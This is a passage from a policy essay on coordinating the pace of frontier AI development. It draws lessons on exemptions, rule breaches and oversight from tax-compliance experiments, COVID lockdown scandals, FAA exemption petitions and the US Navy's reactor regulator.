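OpenAI then asked for rules that would bind everyone. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) headlined their article *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards, with common measurements and a shared procedure for reporting incidents. A company can have selfish reasons for this, since common rules would impose on its competitors a burden it had already decided to accept.

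### The proposals for shared limits

In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more concrete proposal. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he suggested perplexity as the common metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10. Developers would agree on a level and promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own results going back to GPT-3.5, though developers rarely release such figures.

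Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to any that did not.

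Anthropic answered on 4 December, when its chief science officer published the company's equivalent figures and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that perplexity is a poor limit on its own. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. It misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, when the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable in the second stage. Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

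Here, reciprocity between two bitter rivals led to more openness in less than two weeks. But publishing a graph is a smaller concession than delaying a model, and neither company has yet delayed one because of the other's offer.

Anthropic has done somewhat more to let others check its conduct. Its chief executive had called for developers to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development, and the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. It also expects its figures to change if developers coordinate, which implies that it would work differently if its rivals did.

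Whether this leads to an agreement depends on what the companies want. If each would prefer to slow down provided that the others did, they mainly need proof of one another's conduct, which measurements and outside evaluators could supply. If each would prefer to keep racing while the others slowed down, someone would also have to impose penalties. Their essays are not evidence of which they prefer, because a company with either preference would publish the same ones. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* says that Altman described three industry proposals to his staff, and predicts that getting every frontier developer to agree on one will be difficult. Clauses in the existing frameworks suggest why, since a single developer that stayed out could give OpenAI grounds to relax its requirements and release Anthropic from its duty to match the others.

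## When is an exemption accepted, and what repairs the damage of a violation?

AI developers often discuss competition but rarely fairness, so their statements are a poor guide to how much they would resent an exemption. Economists have measured similar resentment more directly among taxpayers, by telling one group that other people pay less tax, telling another group something else, and comparing what each group then does.

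### Taxpayers who learn that others pay less

*A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance*, by Fonseca and Myles, describes an early experiment of this kind that Spicer and Becker ran in 1980. Over ten rounds, 57 students in Colorado received an income and decided how much of it to declare. All of them faced a 40% tax rate. The researchers told 19 students that the average rate was 65%, another 19 that it was 15%, and the rest the truth.

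| What students believed about their own rate | Share of tax evaded |
|---|---|
| Lower than average | 12% |
| Equal to the average | 25% |
| Higher than average | 33% |

Every student faced the same one-in-15 chance of an audit and the same fine of 15 times the evaded tax, so on average cheating broke even in every group. The difference in evasion therefore probably came from beliefs about how others were treated. Students who thought they had an advantage changed their behaviour more (12 points) than those who thought they were at a disadvantage (eight points), but with 19 people in each group that gap could easily be due to chance.

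In 1985 Spicer and Hero tested something closer to a violation by telling 36 students that participants in an earlier game had paid 10%, 50% or 90% of the tax they owed. The figure the students heard made no significant difference to what they paid. People may mind unequal rules more than other people's cheating, but 12 students per group is too few to rule out a moderate effect, and rule-breaking did spread in the much larger traffic-light experiments. The result on unequal rules has held up better. *Inequitable wages and tax evasion* (Dezsoe, Alm and Kirchler, 2022) describes lower compliance among taxpayers who feel disadvantaged as the general finding.

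Manaus, a city in the Brazilian Amazon, calculates property tax from an official land price that differs between 63 sectors, so two nearly identical houses on opposite sides of a street can get different bills. In *Greener on the Other Side*, Best, Caloi and colleagues (2025) found that compliance was 8% lower on the side with the higher land price. Bills there were also 13% higher, which gave residents a financial reason not to pay. To separate the effect of unfairness from the effect of higher bills, the researchers used a 2011 reform that changed the prices but not the boundaries. They also used the fact that land prices matter most for properties with a lot of land and a small building. In the latest version of the study, they attribute roughly 40% of the gap in compliance to unfairness.

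That is a fall in compliance of about 3%, entirely among people whose bills were too high. Their luckier neighbours did not pay more. VoxDev's *When taxpayers see unfairness, they may stop paying their tax bill* (2025) interprets this pattern as resentment rather than reciprocity. Nobody in Manaus had used influence to get a lower land price, so the study measures how people respond to arbitrary treatment. They might respond more strongly to favouritism.

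Two experiments in Dallas County, Texas, used a milder measure: whether homeowners appealed against their property tax. An appeal is legal, so it shows how willingly people pay rather than whether they obey. In *Paying Your Fair Share*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2024) wrote to 50,394 households in 2020 about their own tax, and also told a randomly chosen group the county's average rate. The average was about 2% of a home's value, but some households paid much less because of exemptions and caps. Homeowners appealed less often when they learned that others paid more than they had thought, and more often when they learned that others paid less. After adjusting for people who ignored the letter, the researchers found that raising the perceived average rate by 0.1 percentage points reduced the chance of an appeal by 2.75 percentage points. They calculate that for every extra dollar the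 average household pays, a homeowner is willing to pay another 43 cents.

*Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) reports a 2022 survey of 3,681 homeowners in the same county, which tested what looks like a stronger provocation. In the previous year, 49% of households in the richest 1% had appealed, compared with 8% of those with homes worth $200,000 to $249,000. The researchers told some of the homeowners how often the rich appealed. Homeowners who came to believe that the rich appealed more often thought the gap more unfair, but were no more likely to appeal themselves. Each extra $100 in expected savings did raise their chance of appealing, by 1.3 percentage points. Of 84 experts who forecast the outcome, 70% had predicted that believing the rich appealed more would lead others to appeal.

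The homeowners were angry, though not enough to change their own conduct. Almost a third were willing to pay $30 to stop the researchers from helping a rich household appeal, compared with 4% for a poor household.

The two Dallas results may differ because any homeowner can appeal, while only households that qualify can get an exemption or a cap. Someone who resents rich people's appeals can file one too, and nearly half of the homeowners in the 2022 control group did. This explanation is a conjecture, because neither experiment varied whether the advantage was open to everyone. If it is correct, an AI exemption that any developer can apply for on the same terms should cause less trouble than one reserved for a particular company. The history of methyl bromide exemptions fits that expectation.

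A concession to weaker parties also seems to do little harm. In January 2023 Tres de Febrero, a municipality next to Buenos Aires, cut property tax by about 30% for the cheapest 37% of properties and raised it by about 15% for the most valuable 27%. Households received letters explaining how their own rates had changed, and a randomly chosen group also learned how others' rates had changed. *From Flat to Fair?* (Ajzenman, Cruces and colleagues, 2024) found that compliance rose by 0.8 percentage points among poor households that learned of the increase for the rich. Rich households that learned of the cut for the poor called the tax system fairer, but did not pay more and may have paid slightly less. A repeat of the experiment a year later produced similar results.

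This is mildly reassuring about laws such as California's SB 53, which put lighter duties on small developers. It is also a reason not to rely on opinion polls, because people's opinions did not match their behavior. The rich households in Tres de Febrero praised the reform but paid no more for it, and the Dallas homeowners who condemned the rich did not go on to copy them.

### Key workers, executives and a tennis player

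In March 2020 the British government closed schools to most pupils but kept them open for the children of key workers, such as nurses and supermarket staff. Many key workers kept travelling to their jobs while other people stayed at home. Few people resented this, and on Thursday evenings many stood on their doorsteps to applaud. The exemption served the same purpose as the lockdown, because hospitals need staff to treat the sick. Those who used it also took on a greater risk of infection than people who stayed at home.

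In December 2020 the government excused some business travellers from quarantine when they arrived in England, if their trip would create or preserve at least 50 British jobs. It made a similar concession to executives of multinational companies in June 2021. Opposition politicians complained that there was one rule for those at the top. The government's reason for the exemption had nothing to do with infection. An executive was as likely to bring in the virus as a tourist on the same flight.

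Homeowners in the Dallas research made a similar distinction. In a survey accompanying the first experiment, Nathan and colleagues found that some people would tolerate lower tax rates for others with disabilities or in old age. The wealth of the person who benefits also matters. In a separate survey, Holz and colleagues asked 600 Americans to rate how acceptable it was to appeal against property tax, from 0 to 3. The average rating was 2.5 when the person appealing was in the poorest 1% and 1.9 when they were in the richest 1%.

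This may help to explain the anger over Novak Djokovic, the Serbian tennis player who flew to Melbourne in January 2022 for the Australian Open. He was not vaccinated against COVID-19, but had a medical exemption on the grounds that he had recently been infected. Doctors had reviewed players' applications without seeing their names. The procedure was formally neutral, and the reason for the exemption was connected to the danger, since a recent infection gives some immunity. But Melbourne had been through some of the longest lockdowns in the world, and many Australians assumed that a famous player had received special treatment.

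Australia's federal government did not accept recent infection as a reason to enter the country unvaccinated, and border officials cancelled Novak Djokovic's visa. A judge restored it because the officials had not given him enough time to respond. The immigration minister then cancelled it again, partly because he thought Djokovic's presence might encourage opposition to vaccination. The Federal Court upheld that decision, but it ruled only on whether the minister had acted lawfully, not on whether his prediction was correct.

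Anonymous review guards against favouritism, but the public sees only the result. People first heard of Djokovic's exemption from Djokovic himself, then watched two levels of government disagree about whether it was valid. An AI regulator that exempts a famous developer should expect the same suspicion. It could reduce that suspicion by publishing its criteria in advance and settling any disagreement with other agencies before the developer relies on the decision.

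But explanations do not always help. In the summer of 2020, researchers asked 3,697 Germans about an imaginary state government that refused to adopt a national school curriculum. On a scale from 0 to 1, support averaged 0.45 when the state said it lacked the resources and 0.42 when it said it knew best. Blaming the pandemic made no difference. The study tested a refusal rather than an exemption, but it suggests that a regulator that grants a questionable exemption may not win support for it by explaining it well.

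The lockdown exemptions and the Djokovic case provide evidence about anger rather than compliance. Most Australian adults had already been vaccinated when Djokovic arrived, so any effect on their compliance would have been hard to detect.

### Stretching an exception after the event

Britain's lockdown rules let people leave home for medical needs, and the official guidance said these included avoiding a risk of harm and helping a vulnerable person. *Lockdown* (Faulkner, 2021) reports that the government originally added those words for people in abusive relationships. Ministers defending Dominic Cummings's trip to Durham argued that the exception also covered his childcare difficulties.

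Faulkner, a philosopher, thinks this defence did a kind of damage that the journey alone could not have done. He argues that people obeyed the lockdown partly because they feared a fine or their neighbours' disapproval, but mainly because they thought it was right. The government weakened the fear of a fine by refusing to punish Cummings, and made the rule less clear by widening the exception. Neighbours can disapprove of a breach only if they agree on what counts as one, and people can feel bound by a rule only if they know what it forbids.

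Public disapproval had done much to enforce the lockdown. By 30 April the police had received 194,000 reports of alleged breaches, but they issued only about 14,000 fines, usually of £60, before the rules eased in May. Suppose one of the people making those reports saw a family packing the car to visit the children's grandparents. In April she could be fairly sure that they were breaking the rules. After the government's defence of Cummings, she would have to wonder whether they had a childcare problem that excused the trip. If she says nothing and other people notice, more families may go. Compliance then depends more on fines, at a time when people have less reason to expect them.

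The defence also gave people the police had already fined a reason to claim the same exemption. The day after Cummings's press conference, a vicar asked the health secretary at a televised briefing whether the government would review fines for families who had travelled for childcare. The minister said he would look into it, but the government decided against a review. Keeping the fines confirmed that the looser version of the rule applied to Cummings and not to these families, although cancelling them would have confirmed that the rule was looser than everyone had thought.

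An apology would have avoided this problem. If Cummings had admitted breaking the rule, its meaning would not have changed during May, whatever people thought of him.

Faulkner reasons about the harm rather than measuring it. He assumes that compliance fell sharply after the defence, and the evidence for a sharp fall is weak. But his account also implies that some of the harm would never show up as non-compliance. A family that drives to the grandparents under the wider exception is no longer breaking the rule, but it can spread the virus just as easily.

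AI developers can stretch a rule in the same way, because they write and interpret their own safety frameworks. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its framework, OpenAI blamed ambiguous wording, and the wording may well have been ambiguous. But a company that explains its wording only after a release invites its rivals to read their own frameworks just as generously. The company could avoid this by applying the stricter reading to the disputed model and changing the text for later models.

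### Resignation, fine, apology or denial

Governments responded to lockdown breaches in very different ways. CNN described several of the resignations in August 2020.

| Official | Breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Catherine Calderwood, Scotland's chief medical officer | Two visits to her second home | Apology, police warning and resignation |
| Neil Ferguson, UK government scientific adviser | Let his reported lover visit his home | Resignation |
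| Phil Hogan, EU commissioner | Attended a golf society event in Ireland with 80 others | Resignation |
| Erna Solberg, Norway's prime minister | Birthday gathering above the limit of ten people | Apology and fine, but kept her job |
| Ferd Grapperhaus, Dutch justice minister | Ignored distancing at his wedding | Apology and a promise of milder penalties for everyone, but kept his job |
| Dominic Cummings, UK prime minister's adviser | Trip to Durham | Denied breaking the rules and kept his job |

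Norway held its prime minister to a stricter standard than the public. In April 2021 the police fined Erna Solberg 20,000 kroner (roughly $2,300). They said that they would not have issued a fine in most similar cases, but that she had been the public face of the restrictions and a fine would help maintain trust in them. Many people seem to want such a standard for officials. In a survey in Alberta, Canada, more than 60% of residents said politicians should meet higher standards than the public, according to Canadian Healthcare Network's *Public health campaigns can be ruined by the personal conduct of politicians* (2021).

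Fines, apologies and resignations address different kinds of damage. A fine shows that the authorities enforce the rule against insiders, so it may reassure people as the punishment of competitors reassured American businesses. An apology confirms what the rule means. A resignation removes someone whose advice people may no longer believe, which mattered for Calderwood because she had been asking the public to stay at home. But the government can also lose expertise, and the resignation may come before anyone has established the facts. In 2022 an Irish judge acquitted the four people prosecuted for organising the event that Hogan attended.

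The Dutch promise is the most unusual item on the list. Grapperhaus told parliament that people fined for breaking the distancing rule would no longer get a criminal record. This treated the minister and the public alike, but did so by weakening the penalty for everyone.

No study isolates the effect of any of these remedies on compliance. University College London's survey of confidence in the government can't be used to compare Calderwood, who resigned, with Cummings, who did not, because it began almost three weeks after she left. It did cover Ferguson's resignation on 5 May, and the falls in confidence that Fancourt and colleagues described came later. This is consistent with the idea that a quick resignation limits the damage, but Ferguson was also much less powerful than Cummings and had not been responsible for government policy.

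Canada had a similar scandal in early 2021, when people learned that 16 politicians had travelled abroad against official advice. More of them came from Alberta than from any other province. Alberta's premier, Jason Kenney, at first made excuses for his colleagues, while other party leaders punished theirs at once. Canadian Healthcare Network reports that trust in Kenney's handling of the pandemic fell by almost 10% between August 2020 and March 2021, a larger drop than for any other leader. His excuses may have contributed, but the surveys were seven months apart, with a second wave of infections in between.

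Susan Michie, a psychologist who advised the British government, told CNN that the decision to defend Cummings had made matters worse. The experiments that come closest to testing her opinion had mixed results. Hirschfeld and Thielsch (2022), in *Impact of Crisis Communication Strategies on People’s Attitudes toward Behavioral Guidelines*, showed 561 Germans a newspaper story about a COVID-19 outbreak in a fictional town. The mayor either denied that there was a crisis, played down the town's responsibility, accepted responsibility, recalled past successes or made no comment. People trusted the mayor least when he denied the crisis. But none of the responses changed how far participants intended to follow rules such as wearing masks in public. The mayor had not broken any rule, so the experiment does not test how leaders should atone for a violation.

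Politicians may also have a good reason not to apologise. In a series of experiments with more than 10,000 American adults, researchers described a fictional member of Congress accused of offences ranging from an affair to rape. Participants were more likely to want him to resign if he apologised than if he denied everything, and the gap was larger for more serious accusations. Even when evidence later proved that he had lied, the denial did him almost no extra harm. These were sexual scandals in which he disputed the facts, whereas Cummings admitted the journey and disputed the rule. But if voters respond similarly in both cases, the reply that best protects a rule-breaker may also do the most damage to the rule.

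A better test would describe the same breach to participants, randomly vary whether the official resigned, paid a fine, apologised or denied it, and then give participants a rule to follow, as in the traffic-light task. It would also include a group that hears nothing about the breach. Stephen Reicher, the psychologist who proposed the idea of the anti-role model, warned in the CNN article that too much coverage of violations can create a false impression that everyone is breaking the rules. Even a properly punished breach might therefore do more harm than one that nobody hears about, although a government that hid breaches for this reason would risk a worse scandal later.

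### Exemptions that everyone can read

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regularly exempts airlines, manufacturers and drone operators from particular safety rules. Under Part 11 of its regulations, an applicant files a petition, normally at least 120 days before it needs the exemption. The petition must identify the exact rule, explain how an exemption would benefit the public, and show either that safety would not suffer or that the applicant would provide an equal level of safety in some other way.

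The FAA then publishes a summary in the government's official journal and usually allows 20 days for comments. It can skip this step if the request is urgent or would not set a precedent. It puts its decision, which generally includes conditions and an expiry date, in a public file. A refused applicant can ask the agency to reconsider.

In 2023 Boeing asked for a temporary exemption for the 737 MAX 7, because its engine de-icing system could overheat and damage the housing around the engine. Pilots and a US senator were able to object because the request was public; they would not have known about a private waiver. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a different 737 MAX in flight.

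An AI regulator could copy most of this. Suppose a leading developer has retrained a model slightly and wants to avoid repeating three months of tests for biological weapons risks. It would have to name the duty it wants waived, propose a shorter set of tests with closer monitoring after release, and publish a summary. Rivals could point out weaknesses or apply for the same treatment. If the regulator agreed, it would publish its reasons and let the exemption expire at the next major round of training. A favoured developer could still get an exemption, but only on grounds that its competitors could also use.

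The main drawback is delay, because a petition that takes 120 days could outlast the model it concerns. The regulator could shorten the comment period to a week or two and quickly approve later requests that raise the same issue. Secrecy is easier to manage because the details of a dangerous-capability test could go into a confidential annex, although even a short public summary would tell competitors that a new model was coming.

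The procedure can fail if the regulator cannot judge what "equal safety" means. Aviation engineers have decades of accident data, but tests of AI models are immature, and the developer usually knows far more about the model than the regulator does. Applicants may also find a way to avoid public scrutiny. In 2014 the FAA allowed Boeing not to meet newer standards for cockpit alerts on the 737 MAX, under a separate procedure for updated versions of older aircraft that does not invite public comment. An AI developer with friends in the White House could likewise get a waiver privately, without ever filing a petition. A published procedure therefore protects competitors only if the law invalidates every unpublished waiver.

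### A strict regulator behind closed doors

Armed forces cannot publish a petition for every secret system. The nuclear reactors on US Navy submarines and aircraft carriers offer a different model. They need no licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian power plants. Instead, a separate organisation, Naval Reactors, controls them from design to disposal.

Admiral Hyman Rickover built Naval Reactors after the Second World War, and a 1982 executive order, which Congress later wrote into law, protects its structure. The director serves for eight years and answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, so a commander impatient to get a ship to sea cannot easily overrule the safety staff. Naval Reactors approves designs, trains crews, stations its own representatives in shipyards and regularly examines each ship's crew. It has also asked the civilian commission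 to review new designs, and publishes yearly reports on workers' radiation exposure and on radioactive waste. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident.

For military AI, a defence ministry could set up an office with its own engineers and a director whose fixed term is longer than most ministers stay in their posts. The office would test a targeting system or a hacking model at least as thoroughly as civilian law requires, and no unit could use the system without the office's approval. Specialists from the civilian regulator, with security clearances, would review the most capable models. Each year the office would publish how many systems it had tested, how many it had rejected and how many serious incidents had occurred. A developer that supplied the armed forces would answer to this office for the military version of its model and to the civilian regulator for the public version.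 The yearly figures would give the developer's competitors some reason to believe that it was doing as much safety work as they were.

The arrangement would reveal less than a public petition, though more people would need access to classified systems, and an adversary could learn something even from the number of rejections. Delay is a more serious problem. A reactor design lasts for decades, which gives inspectors time to understand it, but a ministry may receive a new AI model every few months. In wartime, commanders would press the office to approve systems before it had finished testing them. The office would also have to compete with AI companies for engineers while paying government salaries.

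A strict internal regulator can also miss misconduct for a long time. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped checks of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors over exam cheating that had gone on for at least seven years at a nuclear training site. It is encouraging that the Navy found and punished both violations itself, but outsiders cannot know about any it missed.

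They do have one independent check on naval reactors, since anyone with the right instruments can measure radioactivity in a harbour. Foreign governments can also refuse to let the ships into port, which gives the Navy its own reasons to avoid an accident. A poorly tested military AI system might leave no such trace until it failed. The cleared civilian reviewers would therefore matter more in an AI version than they do in the original. Without them, the office would be asking competitors and other governments to take its word, much as the exempt armed forces do now.

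### When an exemption is worth the loss

An exemption can be the right decision even if it is badly received. The lockdown exception that ministers stretched to cover Cummings existed so that people could escape violence at home. Even if the government had known that its wording would tempt others to travel, it should have kept an exception for people facing violence, because otherwise they would have had to stay with an abuser to prevent others from misusing the rule.

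The same reasoning can be written as a comparison. Let B be the benefit of an exemption and R the added risk from the exempt party itself. If N other parties each become less likely to comply by a probability Δ, and non-compliance by one of them causes an expected harm of H, the exemption is worthwhile when

B − R > N × Δ × H

Suppose criminals are attacking hospital computers, and a government agency wants to use a new AI model to repair the software without waiting for the usual tests. Acting now would prevent €60 million of damage, but the untested model would add €10 million of risk. Five developers would each cause an expected €200 million of harm if they stopped complying with the rules. If the exemption makes each of them two percentage points less likely to comply, the expected loss from reduced compliance is €20 million, which is below the €50 million net benefit of acting now. If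 it makes each of them six points less likely to comply, the expected loss is €60 million, which exceeds the benefit, so the agency should wait.

The tax studies suggest that Δ is often small. It was about 3% for the overcharged residents of Manaus, and Holz and colleagues found no detectable effect in Dallas. But nobody has measured it for AI developers, and in a finely balanced group one departure could start a cascade. The calculation also treats fairness only as a means to compliance. Someone who thinks equal treatment matters in itself would demand a larger benefit before accepting an exemption based on status, and might accept one for a vulnerable person even if the calculation didn't favor it.

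The people who want an exemption are badly placed to do this calculation. An agency in a hurry will tend to overestimate B and underestimate R and Δ, and a minister may sincerely mistake convenience for necessity. The hospital agency should therefore have to persuade someone outside its chain of command, even at short notice. The exemption could then expire after 30 days unless the agency had completed the tests it skipped.
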